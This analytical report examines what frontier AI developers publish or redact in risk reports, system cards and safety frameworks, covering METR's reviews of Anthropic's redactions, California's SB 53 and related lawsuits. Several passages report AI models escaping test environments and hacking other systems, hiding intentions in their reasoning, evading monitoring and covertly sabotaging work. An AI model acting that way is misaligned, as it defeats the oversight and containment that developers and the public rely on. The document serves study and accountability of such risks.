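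This is better evidence of motive than a survey, because a company that turns down growth or rearranges its accounts is giving something up to avoid the rule. But in many countries, crossing a size limit can also trigger a mandatory audit, so some companies may have stayed below it to avoid the audit expense rather than to hide information from competitors. The method also provides little evidence about companies far above the limits, which would have to shrink drastically to fall below them.

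OpenAI and Anthropic are in that position under California's SB 53. They could hardly cut their yearly revenue to $500 million to avoid publishing a frontier AI framework. A smaller developer could more plausibly stop training a model just short of 10^26 computing operations, where the law begins to apply, if more training would improve the model only slightly.

### What a thin record costs

Comparing publishing a document with keeping it private works only if people would write the same document either way. Suppose an AI developer would privately write a 40-page account of a serious incident, including a disagreement among its engineers over whether they had ignored a warning. If it expects to publish the account, it instead writes 12 pages that describe the incident accurately but omit the disagreement. The shorter account needs less legal review and no redactions, and it reveals less to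 competitors, so publication is less burdensome by most of the usual measures.

A developer still loses information it needs when a warning goes unrecorded. An engineer who joins a year later cannot learn that a colleague predicted a failure, and an auditor cannot ask why managers overruled that colleague. SB 53's requirement to keep unredacted text applies only to what somebody wrote down.

Lost records could therefore be the most harmful effect of publication, though nobody has measured it. A company that loses a trade secret loses some profit, but its rivals gain. Nobody gains when a company fails to learn from a dangerous incident, and the public may bear much of the harm if it happens again.

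Disclosure can also affect what people choose to find out. *A Model of PO Management*, a theoretical paper about governments, concludes that disclosure makes officials more responsive to the public but also leads them to distort how they gather and evaluate information. Officials who cannot disclose anything have no reason to do this. An AI developer might similarly favor tests whose results will look good in its next system card.

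A duty to publish could, however, improve an organization's records if it would otherwise have written very little. Newer members of the Fed committee seem to have prepared more when they expected outsiders to read their words. Writing for a critical reader can also expose weak reasoning that colleagues would have let pass. Similarly, the forensic investigators said that writing final reports forces them to reconcile conflicting findings and notice gaps in their work.

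Avoiding a written record has legal risks of its own. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that a judge might see a missing report as an obvious attempt to hide information from people suing the company. Another said that when privacy rules required a record of what investigators had found, the firm wrote a separate document for the regulator and kept the privileged report to itself. An AI developer could likewise keep a candid report for its staff to learn from and publish a more cautious one.

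To deal with the problem, Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would keep a company's breach investigation out of lawsuits, even if the company shared it with insurers or regulators. In return, companies would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis about the attack. The privilege would not cover assessments made before an attack, because they found little sign that fear of disclosure was discouraging companies from making them.

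For AI, this could mean publishing the facts of an incident and the relevant test results while protecting engineers' discussion of what went wrong. People harmed by the incident would lose some of the best evidence of negligence, so the required facts would have to be detailed enough to replace it. The company would still decide what to investigate. The payment card industry deals with this by requiring a certified investigator to establish the facts after a breach.

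## What AI developers have redacted from their risk reports

In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, a complete version of its pilot report on sabotage risk and a version without the passages it planned to keep from the public. METR later read the passages redacted from a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and some of the private evidence behind a third report. METR's reviews resemble regulators' checks on company files, except that METR could only comment on redactions, not reject them.

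### The tests METR applied

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on scope, justification, balance and materiality, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For scope, METR described what kind of information was missing and how much. For justification, it considered whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions. Balance meant weighing the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. Materiality meant asking whether any redacted passage affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report.

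METR's materiality test is narrower than the SEC's, which depends on whether investors need the redacted text. A strict reading of METR's test would exclude redacted facts that had persuaded METR to agree with Anthropic, but in practice METR mentioned those facts too.

In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would make misuse more likely, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. It used nearly the same words in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. On paper, this standard is stricter than California's SB 53, which lets a developer remove a trade secret however much the public needs it. But Anthropic does the weighing itself, so the standard means little unless somebody else can assess both the commercial sensitivity and the public benefit.

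### What Anthropic removed

The pilot's redactions were relatively small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be fairly sure that nothing else had been removed.

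METR agreed that these details were sensitive and that publishing them would "plausibly benefit its competitors". METR thought the public would have gained little from any of them and might even have been worse off. The list fits the economic models well because it consists mostly of methods a rival could copy, and METR's description of it includes no embarrassing test results.

METR's judgment is better evidence of proprietary cost than a company's own label, because METR had read the passages and understood the technology. But METR did not estimate the size of the loss, and a rival that "plausibly" benefits might save a week of work or a year.

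Some of the redacted information did matter to METR's conclusions. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, based partly on how much "effective compute" had grown between them. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its algorithms. A rival that knew the figure could estimate how much of Anthropic's progress came from better methods.

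METR recommended that Anthropic summarize this evidence, along with the differences between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. The public version now states that METR received an estimate and some details, but it omits the estimate. METR thought the omission was appropriate. Readers therefore have to rely on METR, which could not directly verify Anthropic's figure.

The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic labeled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the reason for the public safety redaction. METR thought publishing any of the five passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding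 much to the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

The wrong label did no harm here, but it could matter under SB 53, which protects trade secrets but not all commercially sensitive information. However, Hattingh's reading of trade-secret law suggests that most such information could qualify as a trade secret.

METR was much less critical than the European Medicines Agency, which rejected about three-quarters of the commercial redactions that drug companies proposed in its first year. Anthropic may have sought to redact less because it had chosen to publish the reports and knew METR would comment. METR may also have been more lenient than an official with the power to refuse redactions.

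### Facts that never reached the text

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both METR and an internal team at Anthropic saw evidence that was not in the report. Some of that evidence mattered more than the redactions.

Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of dropping them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody could have found this by checking redactions, because it was not in the draft and Anthropic apparently did not know it.

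METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, as it had with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. One was that the model had no surprising innovations, unknown to METR, that would substantially change its dangerous capabilities. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. Even a yes or no can be sensitive, since a "no" would reveal to rivals that Anthropic had an unannounced innovation. If Anthropic published only the harmless answers, rivals could draw the same conclusion from the missing ones.

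METR asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report. It learned, for example, that an automated scan for training tasks that might encourage a model to seek power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that one experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. Anthropic let METR publish both facts, so it is very unlikely to have left them out of its own report to protect them from rivals. It may have thought them too minor to include.

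Anthropic was more protective of how its training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR had to rephrase one point in its review to reveal less about these changes, but it kept its conclusion that they were plausibly large enough that the older model's good behavior was not strong evidence about the newer one. The same kind of information was withheld in the pilot. It can show rivals what improved a model, but it also helps safety researchers judge whether old test results still apply.

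METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) provides the clearest example of how a developer can leave out information without redacting it. In that section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the section, so a count of such redactions would be zero. But the argument relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had only summarized or mentioned, including internal tests, signs of faster AI research, and a survey of 16 employees. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published more of this evidence.

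The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met this threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one participant had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one, according to METR's summary of its original review (METR, 2026). Publishing an accurate count would not have helped a competitor.

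| Report | Redactions METR considered | METR's opinion of them | Evidence outside the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Relatively small: data filtering, training, differences between models, research status | Reasonable; some on differences between models mattered to its conclusions | Answers to a checklist and follow-up questions |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Five | Reasonable, but part of one could be public at little cost | Answers to more than two dozen questions |
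| Automated research section, February 2026 report | None that Anthropic asked about | Not applicable | Survey details, internal tests and monitoring results |

### Who chooses the reviewer

All three reports come from Anthropic, which invited METR to review them. Anthropic could veto the publication of METR's two 2026 reviews, a power METR hopes to limit in future to removing confidential information. METR still concluded that the February report's evidence on automated research was inadequate, although it agreed that the risk was very low. But the public would not normally see a review that a company had vetoed, so readers cannot tell from the published ones whether a veto affects what reviewers write.

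The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework, addresses some of this. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue or reputation. They receive the full report, except for passages Anthropic cannot share without breaking the law or weakening its legal rights. At least 200 employees also see the complete text and can object if the public version leaves out too much.

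Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and its redactions prevent an outside reader from meaningfully assessing its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, decide whether the redactions go that far. Anthropic says its models have not crossed the research threshold, so it could currently publish a heavily redacted report without outside review unless the Trust asked for one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

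A little evidence from other companies comes from early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents would intentionally cause harm inside the companies that built them. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the confidential evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement of the results (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the four redacted anything important to its conclusions. The statement is reassuring about what METR saw, but it doesn't cover the documents these companies write and publish themselves.

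None of these reviews tests how developers use SB 53's right to redact. Anthropic says in its policy that it uses separate documents to meet legal requirements beyond the policy's scope, so it redacts its risk reports under its own rules.

### Larger redactions without an outside review

Anthropic has made some larger redactions that METR's published reviews do not discuss. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers cannot tell what it was about.

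The next report, a 186-page document published on August 14, 2026, lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's model weights from theft. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Anthropic also withheld some weaknesses in how it monitors its models' internal work, to keep them out of search engines and AI training data, where human attackers or its own future models might find them. These redactions protect security, and a competitor that read the missing text might gain little.

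Anthropic also redacted one incident entirely. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, one of its own models, to check the draft report for omissions and excessive redactions by comparing it with internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model wrote that the missing incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but left the incident out.

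The objection is reasonable, although the review took only 24 minutes and the model is not an independent reviewer because Anthropic made it, a caveat included in the model's own output. A developer can usually explain what a model did and why it mattered without revealing the training method or security weakness involved. Under the European Medicines Agency's current rule against blacking out whole paragraphs or pages, Anthropic would have had to try this. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not.

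The same report disclosed some embarrassing failures. For eleven months, Anthropic had run its contractors' conversations with Claude without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The company also corrected its February report, which had not considered this risk. Avoiding embarrassment therefore cannot have been its only concern when it decided what to leave out. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for voluntarily revealing so much, but only on the assumption that it was not silently omitting the worst.

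### How long a secret keeps its value

Anthropic's redactions suggest that some technical details stay sensitive even after newer models are released. The pilot report described risks as of early summer 2025 and came out in late October. Anthropic had released newer models by then, but it still withheld how much effective compute had grown between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. METR still thought this redaction was appropriate.

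Other facts become public quickly. Within ten weeks of METR starting its review, Anthropic had published details about the training pressure on its models' written reasoning in the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card. Competitors could do less with this information than with a compute figure, and safety researchers needed it to judge whether they could trust that reasoning.

Rivals also seem to catch up quickly with what a released model can do. As a rough estimate from benchmark scores, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) may be only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

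If that is roughly right, a developer worried only about revealing a released model's score has little reason to keep the score secret for a year, because some rivals will have matched it long before then.

The estimate is much less informative about training methods. Two developers can reach the same score in different ways, and one may have spent far more than the other. The developer that spent more could still save a lot of money by reading how its rival did it. Followers three months behind the leader may also never discover some of its methods, while the leader keeps finding new ones.

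The estimate also leaves out models that developers keep to themselves. If a company is using a much stronger model internally, its real lead could be longer than three months. The lag for a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, may also differ from the average across many benchmarks.

Delaying a risk report until three months after a model's release could harm the public. If the model is closed and has a dangerous ability, people might already be able to download a similarly capable model by the time the report appears. Nobody could withdraw that model or monitor how people used it. A short delay therefore suits details of methods and security weaknesses better than warnings about what a model can do.

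Anthropic's policy sets no date for reconsidering a redaction. Since Anthropic has promised a new risk report every three to six months, it could review the old redactions each time and restore any text that is no longer sensitive. That would add some legal and staff work, but much less than writing the report.

### Models that only the developer uses

Competitors can learn much more from a report on internal models than from one on released models, which they can pay to use and test themselves. They can learn about an internal model only from its developer, a leak or an employee who changes jobs.

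Anthropic nevertheless disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", in its August report. The model appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's best released models, and the company does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that it correctly diagnosed 62.8% of difficult problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

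Rivals can use these figures, like other test scores, to judge how far ahead Anthropic is, but not to learn how to build a similar model. Anthropic's choice shows that a developer can publish a rough measure of an internal model's ability and still consider the competitive harm acceptable, though a company in a weaker position might not.

Anthropic's policy requires a risk report to cover an internal model if the company has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misaligned behavior or automated research, than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company identifies such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

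Without the 30-day rule, the public might wait about seven months for a report to cover a new model. A report's cutoff can fall up to 30 days before publication, and a model that went into use just after it would first appear in the next report, up to six months after that publication. Thirty days is also much shorter than a three-month lag between closed and open-weight models. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks, and outsiders who don't know the model exists cannot challenge a slow decision.

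METR has suggested what else these reports could contain. It recommends that Anthropic record incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers. It also recommends studying how staff use AI, what opportunities for sabotage this gives the models, and whether early warning signs are becoming more common. Anthropic could publish much of this with little harm to its competitive position. A rival would gain almost nothing from learning, for example, that a model tried to evade monitoring six times last quarter, though describing exactly how it did so could create a security risk.

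Two other measures METR suggests are far more commercially sensitive: how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how much it spends on different parts of AI research. They could give early warning that AI was speeding up its own development, but they would also show competitors how fast Anthropic was improving and where it was spending its money.

A developer could give these figures to an outside reviewer and publish only whether they had crossed a threshold. Anthropic already does something similar, but without the reviewer. Under its policy, a doubling of the pace of AI progress is a warning sign if automation is a likely cause, and in August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This tells readers whether the company thinks it has crossed the threshold without giving competitors the exact rate. If METR or a regulator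 had seen the underlying figures and agreed, the statement would be much more useful to the public while revealing almost nothing more to competitors.

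## Late, missing and vaguer documents from AI developers

METR could review only the reports Anthropic had written. Other developers have released models without a system card, or published less about a new model than about its predecessor. They may be protecting secrets from rivals, but fear of lawsuits or a rushed launch could lead to the same omissions. The kind of information missing is therefore better evidence of the cause than the amount.

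### What the Transparency Index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores 13 AI companies on how much they tell the public about their main models. Of its 100 yes-or-no questions, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks; and 36 concern how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers scored each answer separately, and companies could contest the results before publication.

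The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but much of that drop comes from changes in the Index. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and some of the others became stricter. Four companies were new, and none scored above 32. Among the nine companies that appear in both editions, the average fell by roughly 6 points, from about 55 to 49.

Seven of those nine scored lower than before. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, and Meta fell 29 points, from 60 to 31. One passage of the paper gives Meta's fall as 23 points, but that is the change since 2023. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the Index's history.

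The clearest signs of decline are facts that companies have stopped publishing. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 described how the company warned, suspended and banned people who misused the model, while the card for o3 had much less on enforcement. Meta's report on Llama 2 described which kinds of content the model should refuse to produce, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

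Companies also cooperated less. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined said its team was too busy, which concerns the time needed to prepare a report. Another said that this kind of transparency did not suit a firm selling to businesses.

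The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a separate survey of 13 organizations, describes uneven progress in public documentation while developers increasingly share information privately.

### The reasons companies gave

Google acknowledged that it did not disclose 30 of the 100 items, and for some of them it explained why.

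| What Google withheld | Its reason | Does the reason concern rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and model architecture | Disclosure could reveal trade secrets and help with reverse engineering | Yes, though Google also mentions attackers |
| Total cost of building the model | The figure is highly confidential business information | Probably |
| Training data and how Google acquired it | Attackers could plant harmful data | No |
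| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard way to measure it | No |
| Some information on distribution and effects on society | These are hard to measure | No |

Google argues that the figure for computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if they combined it with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its training data. This is plausible, and it is close to METR's reason for accepting that Anthropic should withhold its effective-compute estimate. It also means that the harm from one more disclosure depends on what a company has already published, so a regulator that considered each item separately could underestimate the total harm.

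IBM answered all 34 questions about data, computing and other inputs, and put the cost of one Granite model at about $10 million. That shows an AI company can publish such figures and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about Google, because IBM was not competing to build the most capable model, and a frontier developer would have had little to learn from a model that cost $10 million.

None of the reasons in the table covers risk testing, although Google earned only one of the five points available for information about risks. Anthropic gave the same sentence for 27 items, calling the information proprietary and citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Readers therefore can't tell which of the 27 would really help a rival.

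Some companies may not have made the effort to disclose more. After seeing their draft scores, companies on average clarified or corrected 19 answers and raised their final scores by about 10 points. Some made new disclosures because the researchers had asked. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, now describe how they protect their model weights from theft, although those two had cited security as a reason to withhold other information. A company that publishes information as soon as a researcher asks for it probably wasn't keeping it from competitors.

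### Models released without a system card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported that about two weeks later the model still had no model card, Google's name for a system card. Critics said this broke promises that Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in 2024.

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. The company said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025).

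OpenAI usually publishes system cards, but not for every version of a model. On March 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro but published a card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks, including some biological research and cyberattacks. The authors knew of no safety tests on Pro, though OpenAI could have run some privately. They later added that Pro models had lacked cards since at least o3-pro.

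If Pro is mostly the same model using more computing power for each answer, OpenAI could argue that the card for Thinking meets SB 53's reporting duty for both. But someone who wants to know the worst the technology could do needs results for the stronger version.

Pressure to launch before competitors is the more plausible explanation for these gaps, because a company that postpones or skips the card can release its model sooner. Fear of what competitors would read is a poor explanation, since they could test each model as soon as it went on sale.

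### Alleged breaches of SB 53

Six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation that a developer had violated it. The group said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards required by the company's own Preparedness Framework. The model was the first to reach the framework's High level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework requires safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

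OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. It had explained this reading in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original text was clear. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence and relied on indirect ones.

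In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI assigns the model a tier from one to three, and each tier has its own safeguards.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and pointed to its system cards, which assess models under the older Preparedness Framework. But that framework has no category for loss of control.

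Competitors could do almost nothing with the four tiers OpenAI left out, since each is a number between one and three. Embarrassment doesn't explain the omission well either, because OpenAI had announced that Astra reached Critical, its highest level of cyber risk. Assigning a tier would have committed the company to particular safeguards, so it may have wanted to avoid a promise it could break. That would be a strange way to reduce its legal risk, because leaving out the tiers may itself be a breach. OpenAI may instead have overlooked the requirement, or assigned tiers privately and thought it did not have to publish them.

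California has responded cautiously. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Around the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack and was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly. Attorney General Rob Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng (2026) in *Rob Bonta*.

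### Whether frameworks became vaguer

SB 53 lets a developer choose its own safety rules and then penalizes it for breaking them. A company is much easier to catch breaking a promise to "pause training until two outside teams approve the safeguards" than a promise to "consider pausing where appropriate." If companies respond to this incentive, their frameworks should have become vaguer around January 2026.

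AI developers' safety frameworks were already vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some had also weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

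These findings show that companies wrote vaguely even without SB 53's penalties, although some may have anticipated the law. Companies could also have made more precise commitments. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of frameworks from before and after January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their frameworks in different directions.

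| Developer | Before January 2026 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework with High and Critical levels, but no category for loss of control | A narrower reading of one High-level safeguard in February; a second framework in May, with tiers and two further risks, manipulation and loss of control |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy with unilateral commitments to pause; a separate legal framework, published just before SB 53 took effect | Legal framework for SB 53; voluntary policy without the unilateral pause commitments since February |

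OpenAI's newer framework covers more risks than the old one, the opposite of what the penalty theory predicts. Google's framework has also broadened, and Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation, one of the risks listed in the EU Code of Practice. Regulation seems to have broadened these documents, even if it has not made their promises firmer.

The more important change may be that Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic said that its new Frontier Compliance Framework would be its framework under the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. OpenAI published its own legal framework three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking its Preparedness Framework. The timing suggests a possible connection,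 but OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and that the new framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

Having two documents lets a developer publish an ambitious policy without risking a fine each time it falls short. That could encourage bolder commitments, but it also makes them easier to abandon.

Anthropic removed its pause commitments in February 2026. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. Fear of SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic had already designated a different document as its framework under that law.

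The competitive pressure here is that a developer that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to companies that continue. It would face this risk even if its promise to pause had been private, because the risk does not come from rivals reading the policy. Publishing the promise mainly made it more embarrassing to withdraw.

Companies also don't yet know how precise California will expect them to be. Ziosi and co-authors write that the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. This uncertainty gives cautious lawyers another reason to prefer general language.

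### Lawsuits and investigations

Wan and colleagues' results help test whether developers are more concerned about competition or lawsuits. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results at release. A rival could learn at least as much from the capability results as from the risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help companies sell their models, while risk results could expose them to lawsuits from people the models harm.

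The fines in SB 53 are probably not the main worry, because other laws can do far more damage. Skadden explains that the fines cover failures to publish, to report and to meet the framework requirements, and the law also bans misleading statements about compliance. Even for the smallest company subject to most of the law's duties, the maximum fine for one violation is only 0.2% of yearly revenue, though several violations would cost more.

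Bonta used two of them when he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges the company broke its internal policies, ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped, and answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

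OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). If that is right, the first company to disclose a problem may face legal costs that rivals avoid by not disclosing it. A reporting rule that applied to all developers would reduce this disadvantage of publishing alone.

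But OpenAI might have been sued even if it had said nothing. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which could have gone to the authorities or the press itself. The public learned from Bonta's complaint, rather than from a risk report, that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had given his office that figure during an investigation.

The public statements that Bonta attacks are also mostly reassurances. A lawyer who read the complaint might advise OpenAI to stop calling its safeguards robust, but would have less reason to object to an accurate table of test results. Developers may therefore respond to legal risk by cutting reassurances from these documents before they cut facts.

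Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) describes the state's claim that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements but relies on "information and belief" for everything else. This difference shows why published statements are convenient for opponents, who can quote them without first obtaining internal files. But Florida accuses OpenAI of saying too little, and a company that had published its risks could answer that accusation more easily.

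Company leaders' statements outside risk documents also create legal exposure. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits cite the leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A developer could face this argument because of an interview even if it published no risk reports.

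Regulators have also followed up on disclosed incidents. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

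The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million, enough to influence what its lawyers let it publish. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and does not cover these tests, so companies may never have to pay.

Legal exposure is therefore a strong alternative to competitive harm as an explanation for why documents disclose so little, especially about incidents and promised safeguards. It is a weaker explanation for leaving out details of computing power or model architecture, which rarely help anyone suing over an accident. Either could explain missing details about training data, as xAI's lawsuit illustrates.

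### Reports at release or on a fixed schedule

The deadline may cause some of these gaps. A transparency report under SB 53 is due when a model is released, and staff are already hurrying to finish everything else by then. If the report isn't ready, the company must either delay the launch or push its safety researchers to finish quickly. Those researchers may then do worse work and have less time for the safeguards.

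Delaying a model's release to prepare a report can harm a developer competitively even if no rival ever reads the report. Suppose a developer expects its new model to be the best on the market for 13 weeks, and preparing the report delays the release by two. The developer loses about 15% of its time in the lead. A later deadline for the report would fix this, but redactions wouldn't help because the harm doesn't come from what the report reveals.

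One alternative is to require a report every three months covering all of a developer's important models. Another is to give developers a month or so after each release to publish a report. Either would give staff time to write carefully and separate the report from the launch.

A fixed schedule could also cover models that a company uses only internally, which may pose much of the risk. A rule tied to releases doesn't cover these models, and may even give companies a reason not to release them. Requiring a report before internal use would create an even worse rush, and companies would resist describing unannounced models. A quarterly report could leave out internal models unless they were much more capable than anything on sale and had been in use for some time.

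The main drawback is that people would use a model, or a company would rely on it internally, before the public could read about its risks. Readers would have to treat the report on the previous model as evidence about the new one. That is reasonable if each model is only slightly more capable than the last and the safeguards have some margin. If progress sped up, a report every three months would be too infrequent.

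The documented cases give this proposal some support. With a month's grace period, Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card would not yet have been late when critics complained. OpenAI would have had to discuss GPT-5.4 Pro in a quarterly report on every important model, whether or not it considered GPT-5.4 Pro a separate model. But a later deadline would not have helped with Grok 4 if xAI never intended to publish a card. There is also little direct evidence of how often the rush to release makes reports worse.

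Developers could also publish a short system card at release, with the results of the most important safety tests, and a longer argument about the remaining risk later, on a fixed schedule. Anthropic already does roughly this with its system cards and risk reports.

### What developers gain by publishing

Anthropic's voluntary policy required the long and sometimes embarrassing risk report it published in August 2026, so the company evidently thought the benefits of publishing such reports outweighed the disadvantages, or at least that it could bear them.

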